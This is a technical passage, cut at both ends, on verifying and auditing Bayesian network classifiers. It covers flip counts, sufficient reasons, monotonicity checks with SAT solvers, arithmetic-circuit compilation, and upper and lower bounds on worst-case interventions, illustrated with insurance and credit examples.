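| C | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 | min(∞, 1 + 1) = 2 |
| B | min(∞, 1 + 1) = 2 | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| A | min(2, 1 + 1) = 2 | min(1, 1 + 2) = 1 |

The answer is the value at the root, A. Changing the first driver's label takes at least two flips, and changing the second's takes only one. As Shih points out, the computation evaluates each node at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the diagram, even if the diagram represents trillions of cases.

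A plain count treats all inputs alike, although a driver can take a class much more easily than erase an accident. The auditor can replace the 1 in the formula with a weight for how hard each input is to change, and make the weight infinite for inputs the driver cannot alter, such as age. For an input with more than two values, the minimum runs over all of its branches.

### Sufficient reasons

For the driver with all three signs, a past accident and a speeding ticket determine the label, whether or not the driver took the class. A *sufficient reason*, which logicians call a *prime implicant*, is a set of input values that determines the decision but would no longer do so if any value were dropped. This driver has three sufficient reasons, one for each pair of signs. The driver with only a past accident has one sufficient reason for being low risk, the combination of no ticket and a completed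 class.

Sufficient reasons also explain the flip counts. The decision cannot change while any one of them stays intact, so a reversal has to break them all. For the first driver, any single flip leaves one pair of signs intact. In the university example of Shih and colleagues, an applicant with all four favorable inputs has three sufficient reasons for admission: work experience with good grades; work experience with a first application and a passed exam; and a first application with a passed exam and good grades. No single input appears in all three, so the university would still admit this applicant after any one change.

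The number of values in a sufficient reason varies greatly between classifiers. Shih examined a network that diagnoses failed print jobs from 16 symptoms. In one case, three observations were sufficient for it to conclude that the printer was offline: the printer icon was gray, the problem was repeatable and the graphics were not distorted. The diagnosis is the same for all 8,192 combinations of the other 13 symptoms. Shih and colleagues also compiled a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. One Republican's classification had 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which contained nine votes. A technician can easily check the printer diagnosis against experience, but 30 overlapping reasons are much harder to judge.

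### Monotonicity

An auditor may also want a guarantee about the whole decision function. A classifier is *monotone* if changing inputs from 0 to 1 never turns a positive decision into a negative one. The rule that requires two of three warning signs is monotone, since an additional sign never changes a driver from high risk to low risk. In Shih's example of an educational test, a student who correctly answers every question that another student did, and more, should not get a worse assessment.

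To check this, one compares, for each input, the diagram with that input set to 0 and the diagram with it set to 1. Every case that is positive in the first must also be positive in the second. Faster algorithms take time quadratic in the size of the diagram. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) demonstrated, with case studies from medical diagnosis and educational assessment, that the same diagram can be used both to explain a decision and to verify a classifier.

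Some classifiers are not monotone only because of how someone coded their inputs. If the insurer recorded "took the class" as 1 instead of "no class", its rule would no longer be monotone, though its decisions would be the same. A decision function is *unate* if swapping the labels 0 and 1 for some inputs makes it monotone. Every naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no inputs is unate, because changing a given input from 0 to 1 always moves the score in the same direction. The earlier rule that requires the "right" car for a driver's age is not unate, because swapping a budget car for a luxury car can make a young driver high risk and an older driver low risk.

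### Changes to the classifier's own tables

So far the classifier has stayed fixed while a case changed. The classifier's tables can also change, for instance when the insurer refits them to new data. The equivalence intervals show how much the tables can change before any case gets a different label.

Let $\alpha$ be the lowest score of any positive case, $\beta$ the highest score of any negative case and $\rho$ the threshold. Chan and Darwiche show that, if positive means a score of at least $\rho$, the decision function stays the same exactly when the new prior log-odds lie in

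$$[\,\text{old prior}+\rho-\alpha,\;\text{old prior}+\rho-\beta\,).$$

In the example, $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=-0.5$ and $\rho=0$, so the prior log-odds can lie between −1.5 and −0.5, which corresponds to a prior probability between 18% and 38%. The log-odds range excludes −1.5 and includes −0.5 because the insurer requires a score strictly above 0. This range is the equivalence interval of the root, so the algorithm finds it without listing all the cases.

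In an input's table, each value has a range within which its weight can move without changing any driver's label. The weight of +2 for a past accident can move between 0.5 and 2.5, and the weight of −1 for no accident can move between −1.5 and 0.5. The original weights correspond to accidents in the records of 67% of high-risk drivers and 9% of other drivers. If those rates were 60% and 20%, the weights would be about 1.1 and −0.7. Both are within their ranges, so every driver would keep the same label.

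These ranges hold only when a single table changes. Suppose the prior falls to −1.4 and the weight of an accident falls to 0.6. Each change is harmless alone, but together they lower the score of a driver with an accident, a ticket and a completed class from 1.5 to −0.3. When several tables change, the auditor can compile the new classifier with the same input order and compare the two diagrams, which takes time proportional to their combined size.

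The ranges apply to the classifier's parameters and do not limit its errors. If the real share of high-risk drivers rises from 27% to 35% and each group keeps the same pattern of warning signs, refitting the prior changes no labels, but the number of high-risk drivers labeled low risk rises by 30%.

### Inputs that nobody has observed yet

Sometimes an insurer has to decide before it has all the information. If it knows only that a driver has had an accident, the running score is 1 and the provisional label is "high risk". The *same-decision probability*, which Darwiche and Choi introduced in 2010, is the probability that the label will stay the same once the remaining inputs are known. Here the label changes only if the driver has no ticket and has completed a class. According to the network, 28% of drivers with a past accident meet both conditions, so the same-decision probability is 72%.

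If the insurer also learns of a speeding ticket, the same-decision probability rises to 100%, because the known inputs now contain a sufficient reason. Below 100%, it depends on the network's probabilities and assumes that the missing values arise as they did in the past. If drivers who have had an accident start taking the class to get a lower premium, more of them will be labeled low-risk than the calculation predicts. The same-decision probability is therefore useful for deciding whether to collect more information, but it gives no protection against an intervention.

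Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used a related average to decide which costly inputs to drop. Their *expected classification agreement* is the probability that the reduced classifier and the original give the same label. If the insurer stopped asking about the driving class and kept the threshold at 0, the two classifiers would disagree about only two kinds of driver, (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). They would agree for 88% of drivers under the network's distribution. Even if that average is acceptable, the other 12% would get a different label and could find that unacceptable.

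### Checking rules with a SAT solver

Auditors often start from rules a classifier should follow, such as "an applicant with these qualities must be approved". In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) check such rules with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

They compile the network into a decision diagram with the 2019 algorithm and then translate the diagram into logical clauses. Logical variables represent the nodes, branches and input values. The clauses require that an active node has an active outgoing branch, that a branch is active only if its input has the matching value, and that exactly one node is active on each level. Every solution therefore corresponds to one path from the root to a leaf.

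To verify an if-then rule, a solver is given the formula together with the rule's premise and a class that contradicts its conclusion. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no case can break the rule. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and it can go on to list others. To check monotonicity, the solver uses three copies of the classifier with increasing values of one input and searches for a label that goes from low to high to low, or from high to low to high. This version of monotonicity allows the label to change in either direction, but at most once.

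Stepka and colleagues timed the method on five published networks, with 20 random queries for each:

| Network | Variables | Diagram nodes | Compilation (seconds) | Average query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| admission | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| asia | 8 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| child | 20 | 41 | 4.5 | 0.018 |
| alarm | 37 | 142 | 220 | 6.6 |
| win95pts | 76 | 260 | 280 | 3.4 |

Translating the diagram into clauses never took more than 0.02 seconds, so almost all of the preparation time went into compilation. Once the diagram exists, an auditor can check an if-then rule without a solver by deleting the branches that the premise excludes and seeing whether any path still leads to the wrong class, which takes a single pass. The clauses are more useful when an auditor wants to combine several conditions or to verify the classifier as part of a larger system. The latter is one of the uses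 Stepka and colleagues have in mind.

They also simulated a bank that must show that its loan classifier follows certain rules. They trained ten Bayesian networks on 10,000 credit records and checked each network against eleven expert rules. Each rule specified values for six to ten of the eleven inputs and required any matching applicant to be rated creditworthy. The best network satisfied seven rules (64%), and five networks satisfied none. Test accuracy ranged only from 68% to 72% and gave little indication of compliance. The network that satisfied seven rules was 72.3% accurate, and one that satisfied none was 72.4% accurate.

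However, all eleven rules require a favorable rating, so a classifier that approved everybody would satisfy them all. An auditor would also need rules about whom the bank must turn down.

In a monotonicity query, Stepka and colleagues took debt-free applicants with a large net worth, a moderately paid profession, steady employment and a spotless payment record, and checked whether their rating changed at most once as their assets increased. Seven networks passed and three failed, including the one that satisfied the most rules. A classifier that rejects everybody also passes, so a pass is not necessarily a sign of good judgment. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the published pseudocode does not require inputs that the query leaves open, such as income and age, to be the same in all three copies. If the software doesn't require this either, a violation could come from a difference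 in income rather than assets. A pass would still be valid, because it would cover more comparisons than necessary.

### Stable labels and changing outcomes

All these guarantees compare one prediction with another, not with the true outcome, which may change when the inputs do. For example, a driver with no accident, no ticket and a completed class scores −3.5. Without the class the score would be −1.5, which is still low risk, so the flip count certifies the label against this change. Now suppose the class teaches people to drive more safely. In the example with the two cars, a cautious driver with a budget car has an accident probability of 0.05 with the class and 0.30 without it. If 1,000 such drivers with clean records skip the class, their labels stay the same, but the expected number of accidents among them, all false negatives, rises from 50 to 300.

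A label that changes can also be right or wrong. A driver with a past accident and no ticket goes from high risk to low risk by taking the class. The new label may be correct if the class improves their driving, but if they attend only for the discount, they are as dangerous as before. The flip count is 1 in both cases, and it doesn't measure how many drivers will make the change. To bound the worst-case event probability, the auditor needs the decision function and a causal model of the outcome in the same calculation.

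## Compiling the causal model and the classifier into one circuit

The augmented network combines the decision function and the causal model, but adding up its complete cases one by one is impractical for a network as large as INSURANCE. Wang and colleagues instead *compile* the network into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of sums and products. Compilation can take minutes, but the auditor does it only once. One pass through the circuit then gives the probability of an event, and the circuit still works when an intervention changes the tables.

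### The network polynomial

In the example of drivers, classes and accidents, consider only risk attitude and class. Write $r$ for a risk-seeking driver, $\bar r$ for a cautious one, $c$ for taking the class and $\bar c$ for not taking it. Every table entry gets a symbol, such as $\theta_{c\mid r}=0.10$. Every value gets an *indicator*, such as $\lambda_c$, which is 1 if the value is compatible with the event in question and 0 otherwise. The *network polynomial*, which Darwiche introduced in 2003, has one term for each complete case:

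$$\lambda_r\lambda_c\theta_r\theta_{c\mid r}+\lambda_r\lambda_{\bar c}\theta_r\theta_{\bar c\mid r}+\lambda_{\bar r}\lambda_c\theta_{\bar r}\theta_{c\mid\bar r}+\lambda_{\bar r}\lambda_{\bar c}\theta_{\bar r}\theta_{\bar c\mid\bar r}.$$

With all four indicators at 1, the terms add up to 1. Setting $\lambda_{\bar c}$ to 0 leaves 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.52, the share of drivers who take the class. For an intervention on the class table, the auditor replaces its four entries and leaves the formula unchanged.

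The length of the polynomial grows exponentially with the number of variables. As *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) points out, a circuit avoids the repetition in it and can be exponentially smaller. Taking out common factors shows how:

$$\lambda_r\theta_r(\lambda_c\theta_{c\mid r}+\lambda_{\bar c}\theta_{\bar c\mid r})+\lambda_{\bar r}\theta_{\bar r}(\lambda_c\theta_{c\mid\bar r}+\lambda_{\bar c}\theta_{\bar c\mid\bar r}).$$

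This takes 8 multiplications instead of 12. The polynomial of the INSURANCE network has 26 trillion terms with 54 factors each, while the circuit that Wang and colleagues compiled for the network has 362,983 edges.

### The causal model as a logical formula

A polynomial with trillions of terms is too large to write out, so compilation starts from a short logical formula whose solutions match those terms one to one. Each indicator and table entry is a yes-or-no variable in the formula. The formula is in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), a list of clauses that must all be true. A clause is true when at least one of its variables or negated variables is true.

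Some of the clauses give each network variable exactly one value. For risk attitude, these are

$$\lambda_r\vee\lambda_{\bar r}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg\lambda_r\vee\neg\lambda_{\bar r}.$$

The others make a table entry true exactly in the cases where it applies, for example

$$\lambda_r\wedge\lambda_c\iff\theta_{c\mid r}.$$

For the two variables above, this gives ten logical variables and 1,024 ways of setting them. Only four settings satisfy every clause, one for each term of the polynomial. The clauses contain no probabilities. The auditor supplies them when evaluating the finished circuit, and can change them without recompiling.

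### The classifier as a logical formula

The simplest way to add the classifier is to write one clause for every combination of inputs, which takes 65,536 clauses for 16 yes-or-no inputs. Wang and colleagues instead start from a Boolean circuit, a graph of "and", "or" and "not" gates that computes the decision. For their Bayesian network classifiers, they obtained it from a decision diagram, and its size was only 799 with 16 inputs.

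The *Tseitin transformation* turns such a circuit into clauses by giving each gate a variable of its own. Take the insurer's rule from the two-car example:

$$t_1\iff\text{under 25}\wedge\text{budget car},$$
$$t_2\iff\text{over 25}\wedge\text{luxury car},$$
$$t_3\iff t_1\vee t_2,$$
$$\text{low risk}\iff\text{class}\wedge t_3.$$

Each line becomes three clauses, so the rule takes 12. A list of all eight combinations would be shorter here, but it doubles in length with each additional input, while the number of Tseitin clauses grows in proportion to the circuit's size.

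The extra variables also keep the number of clauses from growing exponentially. In *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness*, Derkinderen (2024) transforms the formula "$a$ and $b$, or $c$ and $d$" into seven clauses. Multiplying it out without extra variables would take only four, but with 16 such pairs instead of two, the transformation gives 49 clauses and multiplying out gives 65,536.

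Once the inputs have values, every gate has exactly one possible value, so the new variables create no additional solutions.

The auditor then joins the two formulas by putting all their clauses into one list. The formulas share only the indicators of the classifier's inputs. The causal model with the two cars has five yes-or-no variables and therefore 32 complete cases. The joint formula also has 32 solutions, each of which includes the label that the classifier would give. Adding the classifier does not make the polynomial longer, but it can make it harder to factor.

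### From the formula to the circuit

Wang and colleagues used C2D, a compiler from 2004. *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025) describes the basic procedure of modern compilers. The compiler chooses a variable, compiles what remains once with the variable set to true and once with it set to false, and joins the two results with "or". If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, the compiler handles each group separately and joins the results with "and". Derkinderen explains that the compiler also stores the results and reuses them when the same group recurs.

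In the smaller example, where the class alone decides the label, setting risk attitude separates the clauses about the class from the clauses about accidents. The resulting graph has "or" and "and" nodes. To get an arithmetic circuit, the program replaces "or" by a sum and "and" by a product, and it sets all negated variables and all Tseitin variables to 1. The half of the circuit for risk-seeking drivers is

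$$\lambda_r\theta_r\,(\lambda_c\theta_{c\mid r}\lambda_{\text{low}}+\lambda_{\bar c}\theta_{\bar c\mid r}\lambda_{\text{high}})\,(\lambda_a\theta_{a\mid r}+\lambda_{\bar a}\theta_{\bar a\mid r}),$$

where $a$ stands for an accident, and the half for cautious drivers has the same form. To find the false negatives, the auditor sets $\lambda_{\text{high}}$ and $\lambda_{\bar a}$ to 0. The circuit then gives 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.036, the 3.6% from the original calculation. If both attendance rates become 1, the same circuit gives 0.15.

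These sums and products are correct only because the compiled graph has three properties.

*Decomposability* means that the branches below an "and" node have no variables in common, so the program can evaluate them separately and multiply the results. In this example, taking the class and getting a low-risk label are the same event, so the probability of both is 0.52. An "and" node that multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent would give 0.27.

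*Determinism* means that no two branches below an "or" node can be true at once, so adding them counts no case twice. Adding the 60% of drivers who are cautious to the 52% who take the class gives 112%, because it double-counts cautious drivers who take the class. A deterministic node adds the cautious drivers to the risk-seeking drivers who take the class, which gives the correct share of drivers in either group, 64%.

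*Smoothness* means that all branches below an "or" node contain the same variables, so that an indicator affects every case it should. Suppose the cautious half of the circuit left out the accident variable because its probabilities add up to 1. The total over all cases would still be 1, but a query for accidents would count every cautious driver and return 72% instead of 15%. A compiler can restore smoothness with little extra computation by multiplying the missing sum back in.

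When a circuit has all three properties, choosing one branch at each sum and following every branch at each product always yields exactly one term of the polynomial. The circuit and the augmented network therefore agree for every choice of tables, including every parametric intervention. Converting an arbitrary formula to this form is a very hard counting problem (#P-hard), as Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires note in *KLay* (2024), but evaluating the resulting circuit takes time linear in its size.

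### Parents before children

Any circuit with these properties can compute the probability under one given intervention. The search for the worst intervention keeps only the largest branch at certain sum nodes instead of adding the branches, so those nodes must also correspond to choices that an intervention can make.

A sum node *splits on* a variable if its branches stand for different values of that variable. Suppose that, in the two-car example, a compiler put the split on the car at the top of the circuit, above the splits on age and risk attitude. Keeping the larger branch would then select one car for everybody. The result would be 0.0635, which is not an upper bound because the true worst case is 0.126. With age and attitude above the car, the circuit can select a car for each combination of the two, which gives 0.126.

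Wang and colleagues therefore require that, for every variable open to intervention, no split on a parent lies below a split on the variable itself. Wijk and colleagues prove that when this holds throughout the network, all cases passing through a node that splits on a variable have the same values for that variable's parents. Each such node then corresponds to exactly one row of the variable's conditional probability table.

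Sum nodes may not split on a Tseitin variable either. Whether $t_3$ is true depends on both age and car, so the branches of a node that split on it would not correspond to the values of any one variable or to any table row.

C2D follows an *elimination order*, a list of the logical variables in which later ones end up higher in the circuit. To satisfy the requirements, the list must start with the Tseitin variables and place the indicators of children before those of their parents. Within these limits, the program picks the variable at each step using min-fill, a rule of thumb meant to keep the remaining formula sparse.

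How many restrictions the auditor imposes determines what the circuit can be used for:

- A *partial topological order* puts parents first only for the variables in one chosen intervention set.
- A *topological order* puts parents first for every variable in the network. The circuit then serves every parametric intervention set.
- A *structural topological order* also puts the possible new parents of the chosen variables first, so that the circuit covers structural interventions that add those arrows.

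With a topological order, the auditor can change which interventions to consider without recompiling the circuit. For example, the win95pts network, which models printing problems, has 76 variables, and one circuit covers all $2^{76}$ possible sets of variables to intervene on. Wang and colleagues also found that topological orders tend to give better bounds than partial ones.

A circuit compiled from the original network can handle arrows that the network lacks. In the structural test on INSURANCE, the make of car could depend on 12 listed variables, including the driver's age, driving history and mileage. The circuit does not have to contain a table for that many parents, which would have at least 4,096 rows. It only needs to fix the values of those 12 variables before it splits on the make of car. A structural order cannot cover an intervention that reverses an arrow of the original network,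 because each of the two variables would have to come before the other.

### What determines the cost

Compilation takes time and memory of the order of $n\,w\,2^w$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of logical variables and $w$ is the treewidth of the formula, so each additional unit of treewidth roughly doubles both. Treewidth is defined using a graph that has a node for each logical variable and a line between any two that occur in the same clause. The nodes are removed one at a time, and each time all the neighbors of the removed node are connected to one another. The width of a removal order is the largest number of neighbors that any node has when it is removed, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any order achieves.

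If the causal model's formula has treewidth $w$, the classifier's has $w'$, and they share $s$ indicators, Wang and colleagues state that the joint formula has a treewidth of at most

$$\max(w,\;w',\;\min(w,w')+s).$$

The proof first removes one formula's own variables, each of which can gain at most the $s$ shared indicators as neighbors. Removing them can also add edges among the shared indicators, which the proof omits. Suppose the classifier's formula connects every pair of seven variables except one, and the causal model connects that last pair through a variable of its own. The stated bound is then 5, but the treewidth is 6. The bound $\max(w,w')+s$ always holds. For the INSURANCE classifier, whose inputs have three, three and five values, $s$ is 11.

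Either way, the bound shows that a classifier with few inputs cannot make the formula much more complicated than the harder of its two parts. The measured sizes give a better idea of the actual cost:

| Network | Classifier inputs | Order | Width of the order | Edges in the circuit | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance | none | free | 29 | 362,983 | 1.2 |
| insurance | 3 | free | 24 | 167,121 | 0.5 |
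| insurance | 3 | topological | 31 | 794,267 | 4 |
| insurance | 3 | structural | 33 | 1,270,075 | 8 |
| child | 8 | free | 38 | 234,914 | 0.7 |
| child | 8 | topological | 38 | 1,004,786 | 1 |
| win95pts | none | free | 18 | 17,682 | 0.04 |
| win95pts | 16 | free | 51 | 1,210,072 | 3 |
| win95pts | 16 | topological | 58 | 52,266,950 | 77 |
| hepar2 | 12 | free | 53 | 8,096,874 | 49 |
| hepar2 | 12 | topological | 51 | 123,108,407 | 73 |
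| hepar2 | 12 | structural | 51 | 123,164,181 | 75 |
| andes | 12 | free | 41 | 24,787,127 | 272 |
| andes | 12 | partial | 43 | 60,865,146 | 778 |

Ordering parents before their children makes the circuit about 5 times larger for insurance, 15 times for hepar2 (a network about liver disease) and 43 times for win95pts. Also allowing structural interventions adds 60% for insurance and almost nothing for hepar2. For andes, the largest of these networks, a full topological order was too demanding, so Wang and colleagues used a partial one, which still took 13 minutes. An auditor who adds a variable to the intervention set for andes may have to recompile the circuit.

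Adding the classifier can enlarge the circuit as much as the variable order does. The win95pts circuit grows by a factor of 68 with the classifier (the paper's text gives about 400, which does not match its own figures). Setting a few variables splits the causal model into independent pieces, but a rule with 16 inputs keeps those inputs dependent on one another until most of them have values. The factor of 68 is still far below 65,536, the number of input combinations.

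The widths in the table are a poor guide to circuit size. For hepar2, the topological order has a smaller width than the free one but produces a circuit 15 times as large. A width of 51 suggests about $2^{51}$, or two quadrillion, operations, but the circuit has 123 million edges. The widths are also found with min-fill, a rule of thumb that can miss the best order. It found a width of 29 for INSURANCE alone, but the treewidth is at most 24, because the formula with added clauses has width 24 and adding clauses can never lower treewidth. An auditor has to try compiling a model to find out whether it is small enough.

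### Why the usual compression gets in the way

Compilers for Bayesian networks usually save a lot of space by using the specific numbers in the tables. They give equal entries of a table one shared symbol and delete all cases that contain a zero entry. Both shortcuts are correct as long as the tables stay the same, but they can make later interventions impossible.

In the two-car example, 30% of risk-seeking drivers over 25 have budget cars, and 30% of cautious drivers over 25 have luxury cars. A compressing compiler would use one symbol for these two equal entries. But the worst-case intervention puts everyone over 25 in a luxury car, which sets the first entry to 0 and the second to 1, so they need separate symbols. Entries that start at zero cause a worse problem. If no risk-seeking driver had ever taken the class, the compiler would remove that combination from the circuit, and no change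 to the remaining numbers could restore it.

Wang and colleagues avoid both shortcuts, so their circuits are larger than necessary. They point out that an auditor could still compress the tables that are certain never to change. This saves space but leaves fewer intervention sets to choose from, and an auditor who later doubts that one of those tables is stable has to compile the circuit again.

Fixing the event in advance is a safer way to save space. *Exploiting Evidence in Probabilistic Inference* (2012) adds known values to the formula before compilation, which can simplify it considerably. An auditor who cares only about false negatives could add the accident and the low-risk label as facts. The compiler would then drop only cases that are not false negatives, which contribute nothing to the probability of a false negative under any intervention. The auditor could not use the resulting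 circuit to analyze false positives.

### What newer compilers and hardware change

The measurements above are from 2021 and used C2D, a compiler that was already 17 years old. According to *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026), C2D and the newer compilers Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD all produce nodes of the form "if $x$, then one branch, else the other". The ordering rule needs nodes of this form, so a newer compiler could in principle replace C2D, provided that it is restricted in the order in which it picks variables.

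*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes dkc, a program that spreads compilation over many processors. It divides a formula into mutually exclusive subproblems and has each processor compile some of them with d4. The compiled pieces stay on their processors and are treated as the children of a single "or" node. On benchmarks from the Model Counting Competition 2025, with a limit of 900 seconds, d4 alone solved 76 instances, while dkc solved 83 with two workers and 113 with 127 workers. This approach helps with formulas that just exceed one machine's time or memory, but it helps much less against exponential growth. If each unit of treewidth doubles the work, 127 workers make up for about seven units at best.

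An ordered circuit would also limit how dkc could divide the work. The variables that define the subproblems end up at the top of the circuit, so any parents they have would also have to be among them. On some instances dkc was slower than d4 alone, and Xu and colleagues suspect that dividing the problem interfered with d4's choice of variable order. An auditor who imposes an order could cause the same slowdown.

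Derkinderen shrinks compiled circuits by removing Tseitin variables and the parts that become trivially true without them, and reports an average reduction in size of 77.5%. Most of this comes from removing the variables, which Wang and colleagues' method already neutralizes by setting them to 1. Removing the trivially true parts reduces the size by another 22.2% on average. This second step mainly helps when the branches of an "or" gate in the original circuit overlap. Those branches are mutually exclusive in a decision diagram, so the gain may be smaller for classifiers derived from decision diagrams.

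*KLay* arranges the nodes of a compiled circuit in layers and evaluates each layer in parallel on a graphics processor. Maene and colleagues report speedups of several orders of magnitude over earlier methods. This could help an auditor test thousands of interventions on one circuit, but it does not shorten compilation. Each layer also uses a single operation, so a pass that mixes sums with maxima would need some adaptation.

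Classifiers based on naive Bayes might not need the decision diagram. They compare a weighted sum of the inputs to a threshold, which is a *pseudo-Boolean constraint*, and *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* develops a compiler for such constraints. That compiler is intended for describing product variants, however, and neither it nor dkc was tested with parents placed before children, so it is unknown how much either would shorten the 13 minutes for andes.

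## Upper and lower bounds on the worst case

Wang and colleagues compute an upper bound on the worst case with a modified pass through the compiled circuit, and a lower bound with a search over interventions.

### The upper bound: one pass through the circuit

Let $W$ be the set of variables whose tables may change. The program works from the leaves of the circuit up to the root:

1. Set each indicator to 1 if its value is compatible with the event, and to 0 otherwise.
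2. Set every table entry of a variable in $W$ to 1, and leave all other entries as they are.
3. At each product node, multiply the values of the children.
4. At each sum node that splits on a variable in $W$, take the largest value among the children. At every other sum node, add the values.

The value at the root is the upper bound $U$. The maximum stands in for a deterministic intervention because taking the largest branch is equivalent to choosing which entry of a row becomes 1.

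In the three-variable network of risk attitude, class and accident, suppose that only the class table may change and the event is a false negative. For either kind of driver, the branch for taking the class has the value 1, because it leads to a low-risk label, and the other branch has the value 0. The root splits on risk attitude, which is not in $W$, so the program adds there:

$$0.40\times\max(1,0)\times0.30+0.60\times\max(1,0)\times0.05=0.15.$$

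This is the exact worst case found earlier by hand. Taking the maximum matters even more if the event is an accident, whatever the label, because both class branches then have the value 1, and adding them would count every accident twice and give 0.30.

The method resembles an older one for finding the *most probable explanation*, the single complete case with the highest probability. The older method replaces every sum with a maximum, which gives what *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations* (2012) calls a maximizer circuit. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) explains that the result is exact because at most one branch of a deterministic sum node is nonzero for any complete case, so a maximum over the branches can replace the sum. The probability of a false negative, however, adds up many cases. With maxima everywhere, the example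 would give 0.12, which counts only the risk-seeking drivers and misses the 0.03 from cautious ones. Wang and colleagues therefore have to mix sums with maxima, which can push the result above the true worst case.

### Why the result is never too low

The proof compares two evaluations of the same circuit. Let $\theta'$ be the table entries of any parametric intervention in the set. An ordinary pass with these entries gives the event's probability under that intervention. Let $s(n)$ be the value of node $n$ in the ordinary pass and $b(n)$ its value in the upper-bound pass. The proof must show that $b(n)\ge s(n)$ at every node.

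Wijk and colleagues first rearrange the circuit. A table entry may sit anywhere below the branch that selects its value, and they move it onto that branch as a weight. With a topological order, all the weights at a node that splits on a variable come from one row of that variable's table. Every term of the polynomial keeps the same factors, and both passes still end with the same value at the root.

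The induction then runs from the leaves up:

- At a leaf, both passes use the same indicator, so $b(n)=s(n)$.
- At a product node, all values are non-negative, so replacing the factors with larger ones cannot lower the product.
- At a sum node that splits on an unchanged variable, both passes use the same weights, so larger children cannot give a smaller sum.
- At a sum node that splits on a variable in $W$, let $u$ be the parents' values and $n_v$ the child for value $v$. Then

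$$s(n)=\sum_v\theta'_{v\mid u}\,s(n_v)\;\le\;\sum_v\theta'_{v\mid u}\,b(n_v)\;\le\;\max_v b(n_v)=b(n).$$

The first inequality holds because the claim already holds for the children. The second holds because the entries of a row are non-negative and sum to 1, so the sum is a weighted average, which cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. At the root, this gives $U\ge P_{\mathcal N'}(e)$. Since $\mathcal N'$ could be any intervention in the set, $U$ is at least as large as the worst case.

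The last inequality depends on the order of the variables. If the weights at a node came from several rows, they might not sum to 1. In the two-car example, a circuit that splits on the car above age has this fault, so its result of 0.0635 is too low.

Structural interventions need one more step, because a circuit node might not fix the values of the added parents. Wijk and colleagues show that expanding the circuit into a tree that tests the variables in the chosen order does not change the bound. Each node of the tree fixes the values of all earlier variables. If these include the added parents, each node again has its own row, and the same induction applies.

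The original proof by Wang and colleagues, an exchange argument, is longer because it also covers partial topological orders. Different cases can reach the same node by different routes, and an intervention might send them down different branches from there. Wang and colleagues take the heaviest set of continuations that any intervention allows from that node and give it to all of these cases. They then show that some permitted intervention includes all the resulting cases and makes the event at least as probable as before. Following a single branch at each such node therefore cannot miss the worst case.

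(Anyone who implements the method should know that the paper's formal definition of the ordering rule seems to exchange parent and child. Its appendix on elimination orders has the version that the proof needs.)

### Why the result can be too high

Suppose an inspector visits one of two warehouses, numbered 0 and 1. The inspector's choice $A$ is 1 with probability 0.6. A smuggler uses warehouse $W$, and only the smuggler's choice may change. $W$ has no parents, so the smuggler cannot know where the inspector is going. The bad event is that the inspector goes to the wrong warehouse ($A \neq W$).

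The event has a probability of 0.6 if the smuggler always uses warehouse 0 and 0.4 if the smuggler always uses warehouse 1. Randomizing gives a probability between these two, so the worst case is 0.6.

No arrow connects the two variables, so a topological order may start with either. A circuit that splits on $W$ first gives the right answer:

$$\max(\underbrace{0.4\times0+0.6\times1}_{W=0},\;\underbrace{0.4\times1+0.6\times0}_{W=1})=0.6.$$

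A circuit that splits on $A$ first gives

$$0.4\times\max(0,1)+0.6\times\max(1,0)=1.0.$$

This second circuit has two nodes that split on $W$, one for each value of $A$. Both represent the same row of $W$'s table, but the program takes a separate maximum at each. It uses $W=1$ where $A=0$ and $W=0$ where $A=1$, which makes $W$ depend on $A$. No parametric intervention on $W$ can do this.

Park and Darwiche (2012), in *Solving MAP Exactly using Systematic Search*, state the underlying rule for any non-negative function $\phi$:

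$$\sum_a\max_w\phi(a,w)\;\ge\;\max_w\sum_a\phi(a,w).$$

The two sides are equal only if a single value of $w$ is best for every $a$. This holds for the driving class, because taking it never makes a false negative less likely for any kind of driver. In the two-car example, the best car depends on the driver's age, but age is a parent of the car, so a real intervention can vary with age just as the maximum does.

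The 1.0 is the exact worst case if a structural intervention can let $W$ depend on $A$, since the smuggler can then avoid the inspector every time. For that intervention set, the auditor has to use the circuit that splits on $A$ first, because the other circuit would still give 0.6, which is no longer an upper bound. Wijk and colleagues prove more generally that the bound is exact when every changeable variable may react to all variables before it in the order.

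Since every topological order gives a valid bound, an auditor can compile the network with several orders and keep the lowest result. Park and Darwiche tightened their bounds for MAP inference in a related way, by delaying each maximization past as many sums as they could without enlarging the biggest intermediate table. In tests on 100 random networks, their bounds were between 93,000 and 1.5 billion times smaller than those from mini-buckets, the only other method they knew of. An auditor has less freedom to choose the order, because each changeable variable must stay below its parents.

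### The lower bound: improving one row at a time

Any intervention in the set gives a lower bound, because the worst case is at least as bad. To find a high one, Wang and colleagues start with the original tables and improve them row by row:

1. Pick a row of a changeable table and hold everything else fixed.
2. For each possible value, compute the probability of the event if the row puts all its weight on that value.
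3. Keep the value that gives the highest probability.
4. Go through all the rows in this way, and repeat until a complete round brings no improvement.

The final tables are the witness, and the event's probability under them is the lower bound $L$.

In the two-car example, suppose the search has already set both rows of the class table to "take the class" and now turns to the car:

| Row after the change | False-negative probability |
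|---|---|
| Everyone takes the class, cars unchanged | 0.083 |
| Risk-seeking drivers over 25: luxury | 0.101 |
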